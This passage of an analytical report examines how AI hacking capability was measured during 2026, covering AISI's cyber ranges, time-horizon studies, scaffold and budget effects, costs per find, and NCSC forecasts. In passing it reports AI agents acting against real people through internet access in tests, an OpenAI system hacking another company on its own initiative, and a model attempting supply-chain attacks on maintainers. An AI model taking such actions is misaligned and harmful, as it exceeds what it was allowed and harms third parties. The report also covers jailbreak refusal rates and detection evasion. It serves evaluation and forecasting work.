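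The token budget also affects comparisons with older models. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens, so comparing their final scores with Mythos Preview's would credit the newer model with some progress that came from its larger budget. The evidence is also thinner at high budgets, because four models released between these and Mythos Preview each had only five attempts that went up to 100 million tokens.

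### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines.

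The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance. It tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
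| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, about a third of its median time and cost. Many headlines used the five-hour figure, and some compared it with the five months that AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

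AISI says that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research" to solve the range. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models surely improved, but the ranges changed too. A model needs to do less research when it can follow a planted route, so part of the new behaviour may have appeared because Zero Energy required it.

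A new route through a network can come from how ordinary products are combined and configured, without any new vulnerability in the software itself. The result is strong evidence that the models can work out an attack for themselves, but weaker evidence about how many unknown flaws they could find in a given program.

### What made the test easier, and what made it harder

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which make a large difference. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can rephrase a request and try again, so the remaining 8.5% matters. But a whole attack requires the model to keep cooperating for hours while OpenAI monitors the account. We can't infer from the 12 successes or the refusal rate how often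 a member of the public could repeat the attack.

Zero Energy also had no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords, though its machines had automatic protection. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given a competent team plenty of time to react if it had noticed the attack, but whether it would have noticed is unknown. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion tests, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The ability to avoid detection may therefore have improved much less than the ability to attack.

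Earlier models were not stealthy. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems, the best of which used GPT-5.5, on real web applications and on eight simulated networks, some of which contained decoy machines or other defences. The systems adapted their attacks to get past some of the defences, but they also set off the decoys and left warning signs.

The models were supposed to start by breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. But AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services from the beginning, as if they had already gained a foothold. Real networks contain such errors too, but this one removed a stage that AISI had meant to test.

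That stage may have been hard. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of tasks that involved breaking into a web application and 31.7% of those that involved spreading through a network from a foothold. The two sets were not designed to be equally difficult, so the gap is only suggestive. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, which should show how hard that stage is on this network.

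AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored login credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. This may have mattered, since the models' task was to obtain one administrator's credentials. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Zero Energy's network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Most companies now rely on cloud services to manage logins, so success on Zero Energy may not carry over to them. A larger network would give a model more to search through, but it would also have more ways in.

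AISI also limited the models by keeping internet access off throughout, so they could not look up documentation or download tools, as a real attacker would. But according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in an earlier cyber test had used their internet access to act against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls. On Zero Energy, the models also worked without human help. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

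For these reasons, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This holds for this network under these conditions, since AISI did not try to find the best the models could do. But 12 out of 12 is not a floor for attacks on real companies. A good security team could push the success rate well below 100%, and AISI has not measured by how much.

### From no successes to all of them

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Their success rates clearly differ. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate was probably below 22%, because a model with a 22% chance of success would fail 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, Astra's true rate was probably above 78%.

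The underlying improvement could still be fairly modest, because small gains per step compound over a long attack. In an attack with 32 equally difficult steps, the number in The Last Ones, raising the success rate per step from 95.4% to 99.2% would raise the success rate for the whole attack from about 22% to about 78%.

How much GPT-6 Astra appears to improve on GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the test. On Zero Energy, the success rate again went from 0% to 100%. On Irregular's narrower challenges, the average success rate rose only from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those challenges were already nearly too easy for Sol, so they could not show a large improvement. Zero Energy was too hard for Sol and too easy for Astra, so its results show that the models crossed a threshold but not how far each was from it.

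AISI acknowledges that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The token budget can also affect a successful model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. If GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token, its median run used roughly 187 million tokens. A limit of 100 million, as on The Last Ones, would then have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished, reducing its perfect score to 50% or less.

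Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, so time and cost are better measures of the progress between them than the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money that the earlier model did. Time and cost can keep improving after the success rate reaches 100%, though a falling cost partly reflects what OpenAI charges.

The pace of improvement since April is harder to estimate. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. It also hasn't tested other laboratories' models on Zero Energy, including Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, so nobody knows whether that model would have failed. Sol's failure is the only published evidence that earlier models could not complete Zero Energy.

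AISI was surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI has also raised its forecasts repeatedly this year. Its surprise is good evidence that progress was faster than well-informed people expected, but it doesn't provide a growth rate.

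### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is the highest level. OpenAI says that a model can reach it for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

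OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for that model. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical. According to Thesis9, a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor.

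AISI says its results support the Critical rating, in particular the second criterion. The models had only a general goal and found their own way to it through a network with serious protections. Zero Energy is much weaker evidence for the first criterion, because it is one simulated network and the criterion concerns many real systems.

Irregular's assessment seems to suggest the opposite. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result if that range is not fully hardened, which is plausible for a network with missing updates, some protections off and nobody responding to alarms. Whether it was protected enough to count for OpenAI's threshold is a matter of judgement. OpenAI has good reason to choose the higher rating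 when in doubt, because underestimating such a model could do far more harm than restricting it unnecessarily.

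## Why the milestones do not form one series

Nearly every public measure of AI hacking ability rose quickly between the SQLite flaw in 2024 and the attacks on Zero Energy in November 2026. But the results measure different things under different rules, so much of the shape of a single curve drawn through them would reflect changes in measurement.

| Case | Date | Unit | Measured by | Human help | Budget or cost | Failures reported? |
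| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single flaws in SQLite, Linux and OpenSSL | 2024 to January 2026 | Confirmed flaws | The finders, with maintainers confirming | People chose the targets, sometimes the exact code | Mostly unpublished | Only by Heelan |
| AI Cyber Challenge | August 2024 and 2025 | Share of planted flaws | The organisers | None during the contest | Up to $135,000 per team in the final | Yes |
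| CyberGym | June 2025 to November 2026 | Share of known flaws reproduced | Mostly the systems' developers | A description of each flaw | Varies, often not stated | Yes |
| Time horizons | July 2025 to May 2026 | Human time at 50% or 80% success | Peters, Lyptus, AISI | None during a task | From 25 tool uses to 10 million tokens | Yes |
| Mythos Preview and Glasswing | April to November 2026 | Candidates, confirmed flaws, patches | Anthropic, its partners and outside reviewers | People checked some of the reports | Up to $100 million in credits | False alarms in part, missed flaws no |
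| Published vulnerabilities | January to August 2026 | New entries per month | Google, from public records | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| AISI's cyber ranges | April to November 2026 | Steps and completed attacks | AISI | Access to the network at the start | Up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | Yes |

The cases all show change in the same direction, and most show it at a similar speed. New tests also tend to become too easy soon after they appear. CyberGym stopped distinguishing between the best models about ten months after its release, and AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

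The milestones are measured in units that don't convert into one another. Finding 86% of planted flaws and succeeding in 12 of 12 network attacks are different tasks, so going from one to the other isn't a gain of 14 percentage points. Even counts of flaws can mislead when listed together. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists three milestones from the summer of 2025: more than 1,000 vulnerabilities submitted by the company XBOW to the bug-bounty site HackerOne, 54 from the AI Cyber Challenge, and Big Sleep's finds, of which Google had announced 20. Plotted in that order, the counts would fall steeply, as if AI were rapidly getting worse. The essay also calls the 54 flaws "new", although the organisers had planted them.

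### From six minutes to three hours

Two studies of time horizons show how large the distortion can be, even when both use the same unit. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus found 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026. That is 31 times as long, or 4.95 doublings, in eight months:

8 / log₂ 31 = 1.6 months per doubling.

But when Lyptus measured old and new models the same way, it found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, as The Decoder reported. Starting from 3.1 hours, a one-year forecast is about 13 hours at the Lyptus rate and about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, at the spliced rate.

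At one doubling every 5.7 months, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in eight months. The remaining factor of 12 comes from the change of study. On Lyptus's scale, the best models of mid-2025 would have had a horizon of roughly 70 minutes. (GPT-5.3 Codex was above the trend line, so the true improvement was probably somewhat larger than 2.6-fold and the effect of the change somewhat smaller than 12-fold.)

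Much of that factor probably comes from changes in the human times assigned to the tasks. Both studies used the same five benchmarks, but Peters's times differ from those in agentlab-fun's summary of Lyptus.

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
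| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus had only 291 tasks, against Peters's 552, so it must have left many out, which may explain some of the shift. But the time for the shortest Cybench task also rose from 2 minutes to 37. If experts decide that a puzzle takes 37 minutes rather than 2, every model that solves it gets a longer horizon without having improved.

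Lyptus also added tasks based on real vulnerabilities, including some from CyberGym with assigned times of about three hours or more. Recent models do well on CyberGym, where they get a description of the flaw, and each success on a task of that length raises the fitted horizon. Finally, Peters allowed a model at most 25 tool calls, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, and combining that figure with Peters's six minutes gives a doubling time of 1.2 months.

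The remedy is to test at least one model both ways, which gives a conversion factor between the two scales. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks relies on such overlaps, but building it still required judgement. For instance, Epoch AI treated 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit.

### The model and the system around it

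A milestone is usually named after a model, but the result also depends on the scaffold, the budget and any work people did beforehand. The sharpest dispute over how to divide the credit began within two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISLE, the company that had found the OpenSSL flaws, took the code behind two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries and gave it to small, cheap models.

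In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that all eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third called the code robust. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in its system rather than its model, and that cheap models searching everywhere would find more flaws than a single highly capable model that has to guess where to look.

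However, the models received only the vulnerable function and an explanation of its context. The OpenBSD prompt also included a hint to consider what happens when a sequence number wraps around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a good scaffold narrows the search in much the same way before the model assesses the code.

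A reader then suggested testing the *repaired* FreeBSD function, and most of the models still called it vulnerable. They recognised it as safe in only six of 19 runs, and three of those were from one model. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than recently repaired code, but even a 1% rate would produce about 100 in a search of 10,000 functions.

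To test how much the isolation mattered, the security company Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, and ran each model eight times on each input (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together made the FreeBSD flaw their main finding in 2 of 24 runs on the whole file and in all 24 on the function alone. For the OpenBSD flaw, their explanation was at least partly correct in none of the 24 runs on the whole file and in 16 of 24 on the function alone, but only one of those 16 explanations was complete.

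So isolating the code is a large part of the work. The experiment is weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have done it, because Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview under the same conditions and did only eight runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used a thousand, though many of those presumably looked at other files.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* supports Fort more strongly. Its workflow split files into smaller pieces for the models to examine. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, after failing all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs on it. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so a thousand files would cost up to $30,000, not far above the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. However, Vidoc already knew which files to scan, and neither model fully reproduced Mythos Preview's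 FFmpeg flaw.

Other experiments hold the model fixed without relying on famous flaws. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds on the same tasks with the same $10 limit. It found and fixed a flaw in 10.6% of the tasks with Claude Code and 5.4% with OpenHands, which used up tokens by reading entire files. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 37.9% with the limit and 62.6% without it.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) found an even larger effect for flaws that let one user reach another's data. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall, the share of known flaws it found, varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. That exceeds the gap between the best and worst of the 17 model configurations Semgrep tested without its own scaffold. Mythos came 15th of the 17 on recall, finding 20 of 144 flaws. But it ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of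 flaw, and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method. Semgrep sells its own scaffold, so it has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter.

The token budget has a more regular effect on scores. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Scores measured with different budgets therefore do not belong on the same chart.

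### What a find costs

Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, does not remove the problem of unequal budgets, because it also depends on the budget per attempt. AISI, which attributes the idea to Irregular, finds that cost per success first falls and then rises as that budget grows. With a very small budget almost no attempts succeed, and with a very large one the money goes into attempts that can no longer succeed.

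Models can also rank differently when compared at equal running cost than when compared by success rate. XBOW, which tests websites by attacking them, tried Mythos Preview on old versions of web applications with known flaws. Each model had 80 actions to find a flaw and demonstrate an exploit. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. But it was due to cost five times as much per token as an Opus model, and at equal running cost it was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks. Ziegler thought it was often better to let GPT-5.5 work for as long as necessary.

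Cost per success can make a cheap model look better than it is. Suppose model A costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model B costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time. A success costs $16.67 with A and $10 with B. If attempts are independent, $10 buys five attempts with B and a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for one attempt with A. But if B always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, five attempts still solve only 20%. Shi and colleagues found results closer to the second case: models overwhelmingly failed again when they retried a failed task without guidance. B also loses some of its advantage if people have to check its false alarms.

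Published costs per find cover such different things that a trend through them would be meaningless. Two researchers did the kernel study in the second row, and Semgrep's *Mythos* cites it as an example of what cheaper models can do.

| Search | Cost per result | What counts as a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heelan with o3, May 2025 | About $3.40 | Finding a known flaw again, before anyone checks the reports |
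| Kernel study, by April 2026 | $4 | A bug in an operating system kernel |
| Trail of Bits, August 2025 | About $1,400 | A planted flaw, including work on patches |
| GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's test, August 2026 | $0.23 | A correct report of a flaw Semgrep already knew |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About $1,280 | A working exploit for the Linux kernel, plus a patch |

The cost falls about 6,000-fold between the August 2025 and August 2026 figures, then returns almost to its August 2025 level two months later. Prices also change for commercial reasons. OpenAI's price cut for o3 in June 2025, for example, did not make the model better at finding flaws.

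### Which results become public

A company will announce that it found a 27-year-old flaw but has little reason to report a month of finding nothing. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of a spectacular find, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. With 100 teams, the chance is over 99%. Announcements can therefore increase because more teams are searching, even if the models stay the same.

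Developers also decide which tests to publish. Anthropic had long used benchmarks to track its models' ability to find and exploit flaws, but for Mythos Preview it emphasized finding zero-days. A count of zero-days cannot extend a series of benchmark scores. Anthropic did compare two models on the same Firefox exploit task, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* notes that the company designed and ran the test itself.

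The choice of test can change how capable a model looks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, the model with the 3.1-hour horizon, completed none of the scenarios in a test of longer operations. An announcement could have led with either result and still been honest. Ziegler reported that Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether commands were safe to run against a customer's site, with 77.8% of its answers correct against 81.2%.

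The milestones are also hard to date. A chart normally places a model at its release, but the developer has had it for longer, and outsiders may have tested an unfinished version. Epoch AI found that some comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Glasswing's partners received. Over short periods, small differences in dates can noticeably change the estimated growth rate. If growth over eight months implies a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same growth over six months implies 4.3 months.

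Some models never appear on the charts. According to Willison's account of OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company had started training an experimental, unreleased model in May 2026. The public learned of the model because of the attack. Undisclosed models make the public record lag behind what the laboratories have, but undisclosed failures make AI look more reliable than it is. Outsiders cannot tell how far these two errors cancel out.

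### The case for a fast trend anyway

These measurement problems do not show that progress was slow. AISI lists faults in its own estimates but points out that the direction and the rapid growth were the same across the models, methods and independent data it examined. This argument is strong because the faults have different causes. Memorised answers can raise a CyberGym score but not a count of previously unknown flaws, and more spending can raise the number of published vulnerabilities but not a score on a test with a fixed budget. Companies' choices about what to publicise also do not affect which attempts AISI counts.

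Suppose four measures each had a 30% chance of rising sharply even if the models had barely improved. If their errors were independent, all four would rise sharply only 0.8% of the time. But the errors are not fully independent, since most of the studies test the same few companies' models and better scaffolds improve the results in all of them. If there were a 10% chance that one shared cause had pushed up every measure, adding more measures of the same kind could not bring the chance of them all rising without much improvement in the models below 10%.

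Growing budgets are the most obvious shared cause, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also improved in tests that held the budget fixed. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In a comparison by Anthropic that Willison quotes, Mythos Preview took full control of a program's execution in 6% of trials and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. RAND reached a similar conclusion from tests with human participants. Both novices and fairly skilled users who had the help of 2025 chatbots had failed at some of its tasks, but publicly available agents had since made those tasks feasible for anyone who could install Claude Code.

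Rapid improvement is therefore much better supported than any particular rate. The seven measures use different units and most have no doubling time, so they can all show fast growth without establishing a common rate. In its own summary, AISI says the length of tasks models can complete has doubled "on the order of months, not years".

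## Forecasts made along the way and how they fared

Forecasts of AI's cybersecurity capabilities have mostly underestimated how quickly they would improve. Forecasts of how attackers would use AI are harder to score, because many are vague and the most specific ones extend to 2028. The clearest numerical miss was in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview performed far better than either of AISI's two estimated growth rates implied.

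### The NCSC's assessments

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI will affect cyber threats. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the series to 2028 in autumn 2026. The forecasts for 2028 in the table come from the NCSC's annual review, as reported in Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), and from an earlier speech covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

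The NCSC's probability terms have fixed numerical meanings, which the third column gives.

| Published | Forecast | Term and meaning | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Apparently did not happen |
| January 2024 | Only attackers who are already capable gain from AI in developing exploits, in the near term | Highly likely (80–90%) | Unclear |
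| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities becomes the most significant use of AI in cyber operations | Highly likely (80–90%) | Right so far |
| May 2025 | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain (95% or more) | Probably right |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Happened in tests |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | No agreed measure |
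| May 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for defence by 2027 | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Not yet |
| Before November 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely (55–75%) | Open |
| November 2026 | A ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Open |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Open |

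In January 2024 the NCSC expected exploit development and vulnerability research to keep relying on human expertise "in the near term". That was true in 2024, when the best public results were GPT-4 exploiting flaws that someone had described to it and Big Sleep finding one flaw in SQLite with a lot of help. It was much less true by the end of the forecast's two-year period in January 2026, when OpenSSL published the 12 flaws that AISLE had found. The NCSC had assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". The reasoning models of late 2024 fell well short of its own example of transformative AI, artificial general intelligence, although one could argue that they still broke the assumption.

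The forecast that only capable attackers would gain is also unclear, because a table in the same assessment contradicts it. The table lists a "moderate uplift (from low base)" in malware and exploits for novices, but only a minimal one for organised crime groups. Any outcome for novices would therefore have matched either the forecast or the table.

The most accurate forecast in the 2025 assessment was that the biggest change would come from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 11 months later. The forecast about known flaws also fits the increase Google found in attacks on flaws with a public patch, although Google could only suggest that AI was the reason.

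The NCSC's forecast about full automation, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", was the least accurate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every attempt without human help, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that there was no planted route. Four months earlier, an OpenAI system had hacked another company on its own initiative, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

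The NCSC's forecast was about the "development" of such attacks, and on that wording I would count the event as having happened, well before the end of 2027. Someone who reads it as a forecast about hostile states and criminals would say it is still open. The reading affects the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If we take "unlikely" as 30%, the NCSC scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on the first reading and would score 0.09 on the second if no such attack occurs.

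Even a score of 0.49 on a single question is weak evidence of poor judgement, since about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. Another report, from 2026, took a similar view to the NCSC's. TechInformed summarised that report's findings in a headline as saying that AI still could not run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans.

Most of the 2025 assessment can't be scored this way. Five of its six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and several would be hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that insufficient security will give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. That judgement is little evidence of how well the NCSC can predict AI progress, though it may be sound advice. The assessment also includes a useful warning that "technical surprise is likely", where "likely" means a 55–75% chance on the NCSC's scale.

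### "Not years, it is months"

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as Martin reports.

The agencies gave no probability and did not say how many months they meant. Their forecast did well on capability, because two models solved AISI's hardest range within six months. But it partly described capabilities that already existed. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that models able to exploit security weaknesses were already available, including older commercial models and open-source ones. Whether the forecast was right about attacks remains unsettled. In November, Martin reported that experts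 had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also said that month that there was "a real prospect" of cyber incidents soon increasing more sharply than ever before, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). "Real prospect" is not one of the NCSC's defined terms, so it has no number attached. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), calls it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals.

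The ransomware forecast for 2028 is the easiest of the new ones to check, but some of its terms need defining first. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that a model wrote or malware that consults a model while it runs. The first kind is much easier to produce and much harder to identify afterwards. "By 2028" could mean before January 2028, 14 months after the forecast's publication, or by the end of that year, 26 months after. If the monthly risk is constant, an 85% chance overall implies about 13% a month for the earlier deadline and 7% for the later one.

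### Testing AISI's growth rates on later data

AISI's time horizons allow a more precise test because they are numerical. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Extrapolating from there to early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives a horizon of about 28 minutes using AISI's first doubling time (8 months) and about 40 minutes using its second (4.7 months).

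Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish its horizon, but they put some limit on how short it could be. If each task takes a person ten hours and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a model with a 40-minute horizon would succeed at each task 21% of the time, and at all six about once in 11,000 tries. For the chance of six successes to reach even 5%, the horizon would have to be about 3.9 hours, nearly six times the 40 minutes of the faster prediction.

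This comparison is rough, for several reasons:

- **The human times.** AISI timed few people on the long tasks. For a 40-minute horizon to give a 5% chance of six successes, though, the six tasks would have to take less than two hours each rather than ten.
- **Independence.** The calculation treats the six tasks as separate tests. If they need similar skills, a model that can solve one can probably solve the others, and six successes are less surprising.
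- **The starting point.** Both predictions start from a single model, which may lie below the trend. A starting horizon of 32 minutes would double them.
- **The date.** AISI published these results in May, after it had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Counting to mid-May raises the predictions to 31 and 48 minutes.

Together, the last two corrections bring the faster prediction to a little over an hour and a half, still less than half of 3.9 hours. So I'm fairly confident that the model was above trend, but much less confident about how far above.

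AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling time in February from models that already existed, so only about two months of the test period came after the estimate. At that rate, growth over two months would be only a third. AISI also never offered the curve as a forecast, and described the fit as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, does not think Mythos Preview broke a trend. It noted that the best models at the start of 2026 scored around 80% on one benchmark, and it called the 93% that Anthropic reported for Mythos "only slightly above" the projected level. But that gain cut the failure rate by about two thirds, from around 20% to 7%. The Forum also considers the models' ability to find real vulnerabilities to be on trend, citing a list of discoveries from 2024 and 2025. Those discoveries came from different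 systems with different amounts of help, so they don't define a trend precisely enough to judge whether a model fits it. Epoch AI's index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, is a better basis for comparison.

Later tests also show rapid gains, but the rates differ. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, whose challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks.

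| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels predict model performance imperfectly. The Elite challenges are still hard enough to measure improvement in the next models.

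### Choosing a curve

In May, AISI could not tell whether the miss in spring reflected an increase in the growth rate or a single jump. Several kinds of curve can fit a short series of measurements, and they differ mostly in their projections.

Suppose a model's horizon was 1 hour at the first measurement, 2 hours at the second and 4 hours now, with 4.7 months between measurements. (These are invented numbers, though 4 hours is close to the cautious figure for Mythos Preview.) Here are four curves that pass through or near those points:

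- **Exponential.** The horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months.
- **Faster than exponential.** The next doubling takes 4.7 months, and each one after that takes 15% less time than the one before.
- **Logistic.** Growth starts out almost exponential but levels off at 40 hours, about a working week.
- **Step change.** The horizon normally doubles every 8 months, and a one-off jump occurred just before the latest measurement.

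| Curve | 9.4 months ago | 4.7 months ago | Now | In 12 months | In 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 1.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 4 hours | 23 hours | 138 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 1.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 31 hours | 1,960 hours |
| Logistic | 1.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Step change | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 4 hours | 11 hours | 32 hours |

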